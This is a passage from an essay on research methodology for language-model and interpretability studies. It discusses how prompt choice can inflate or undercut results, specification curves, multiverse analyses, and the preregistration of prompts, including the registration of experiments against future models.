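| 5 ± 30 points | This design can't tell |

Noël's work is an example of the last case. An early version recommended leaving out the first and last layers when searching for the best one. Noël then tested this advice on new framings, with the expected direction of the effect fixed in advance. The interval for the change in the generalizability coefficient ran from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. Withdrawing it was reasonable, but Noël also writes that the restriction "does not improve" the coefficient. The interval doesn't support that claim, because it is consistent with a large improvement.

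*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a much larger example of this order of work. AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reanalysed 324 finance papers. For each paper, they reproduced the main estimate, built a grid of alternative analyses, ran them all, and counted how many found an effect in the same direction as the original claim. One agent had to finalize the grid before any agent ran an alternative. The agents that rebuilt the data could not test the effect, and none could read published criticism of the paper. In an interpretability reanalysis, the equivalent would be to have the new templates written by someone who hasn't seen how the model responds to them.

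### Critics can choose their prompts too

Authors can inflate a rate, and critics can make a result appear to fail, by reporting only the template that suits their case. Suppose an effect is equally strong in every template, and a test on any one template has an 80% chance of detecting it. A critic who tries ten templates will find at least one "failure" 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the critic publishes only that one, readers will conclude that the effect is fragile.

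A specification curve limits this freedom for both sides. The researcher runs the experiment under every combination of a set of reasonable choices and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid underneath marks which choices produced each result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) contains such curves for ten papers. It plots each estimate as a ratio to the published one, so 1 means the same result and a negative value means a result with the opposite sign. Each grid shows the three choices that most often overturned the finding.

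Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives an example from research on model behaviour. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The 2,430 specifications varied the model family, the system prompt, the questions, the way the number appeared, its distance from the right answer, and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

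The extremes of such a curve are weak evidence by themselves, because the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would lie far apart even if none of the choices mattered. The share of specifications that support a claim is also easy to manipulate. If an effect appears in five of six templates, a critic who adds five paraphrases of the sixth can report that the effect appears in only five of eleven.

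Social scientists disagree about how to interpret these collections of results, which they call multiverse analyses. *IPMAN* (2026) cites one with 3.6 billion specifications, whose results seemed to show that political science lacks robustness. According to *IPMAN*, scholars mostly object to such conclusions and prefer to focus on the specifications instead of the overall set of estimates, but the usual plots don't support this use well. For prompts, too, it is more useful to ask which wordings change the result, because the answer doesn't depend on how many near-duplicates the grid contains.

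### Committing to the prompts in advance

With preregistration, researchers publish a time-stamped plan before they collect data, so readers can tell which analyses they planned and which they chose after seeing the results. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on language models, researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for excluding responses. If they plan to test several wordings or models, they have to list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They also have to disclose how many prompts they tried while developing the experiment, since the registered prompt may be the best of 15.

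The plan can allow changes if it states the rule for making them. One of Vaccaro's examples is switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Researchers can also do exploratory analyses if they label them as exploratory.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) shows how detailed such a plan can be. For one of its four studies, the plan specified the wording of the task, how to read a yes or no from the answer, and the denominators of the reported rates. It also allowed only one change of graphics card, before the first replication call. The public record includes a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited the file.

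Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a prompt that works, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the search. But a researcher can still run the search first and register the winning prompt afterwards, and the template relies on them to admit it.

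Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose closing this loophole by having researchers register their prompts, their analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released. Because that model doesn't exist when they register, they can't tune their prompts to it.

A test of the protocol covered 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. It used two tasks with no real effect, so any finding was false. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven false findings disappeared.

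Chance may explain much of the 72.7%. The task was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and a finding counted as false if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of random findings would also vanish on the next model. If the protocol mainly removes lucky results, it is still useful, but the 72.7% is poor evidence that prompts tuned to one model fail on others.

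Interpretability researchers could use the protocol for claims about language models in general, but they can't use a later model to test a claim about the internals of one particular model. The closest substitute is to register the analysis and then have someone else write new prompt templates, which the researchers could not have tuned their method to.

Critics can preregister their predictions too. Noël wrote down two predictions before looking at the relevant data from additional model families. The prediction that how the prompts were presented would matter more in larger models was wrong, and the one about a single Qwen3 model was right. Readers can trust the rest of the analysis somewhat more because the paper reports the failed prediction.

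*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should. It also cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, but recommended it overall.

### Openness attracts criticism

Noël could reanalyse the studies by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek only because both groups had released their files, and argues that the release should count in their favour. Noël names both studies because readers can't verify an anonymous reanalysis. Joshi and colleagues instead withheld the list of papers they audited, to avoid singling out authors for habits the whole field shares. This is fair to the authors, but it makes individual ratings harder to dispute.

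If readers penalise every published correction, researchers have a reason to keep their files private. A paper that doesn't release its prompts and scores may have the same problems, and the lack of a reanalysis is not evidence that its result would hold up under one. Reviewers could reduce the disadvantage to groups that share their files by asking every group to submit prompts and per-prompt scores with its paper.
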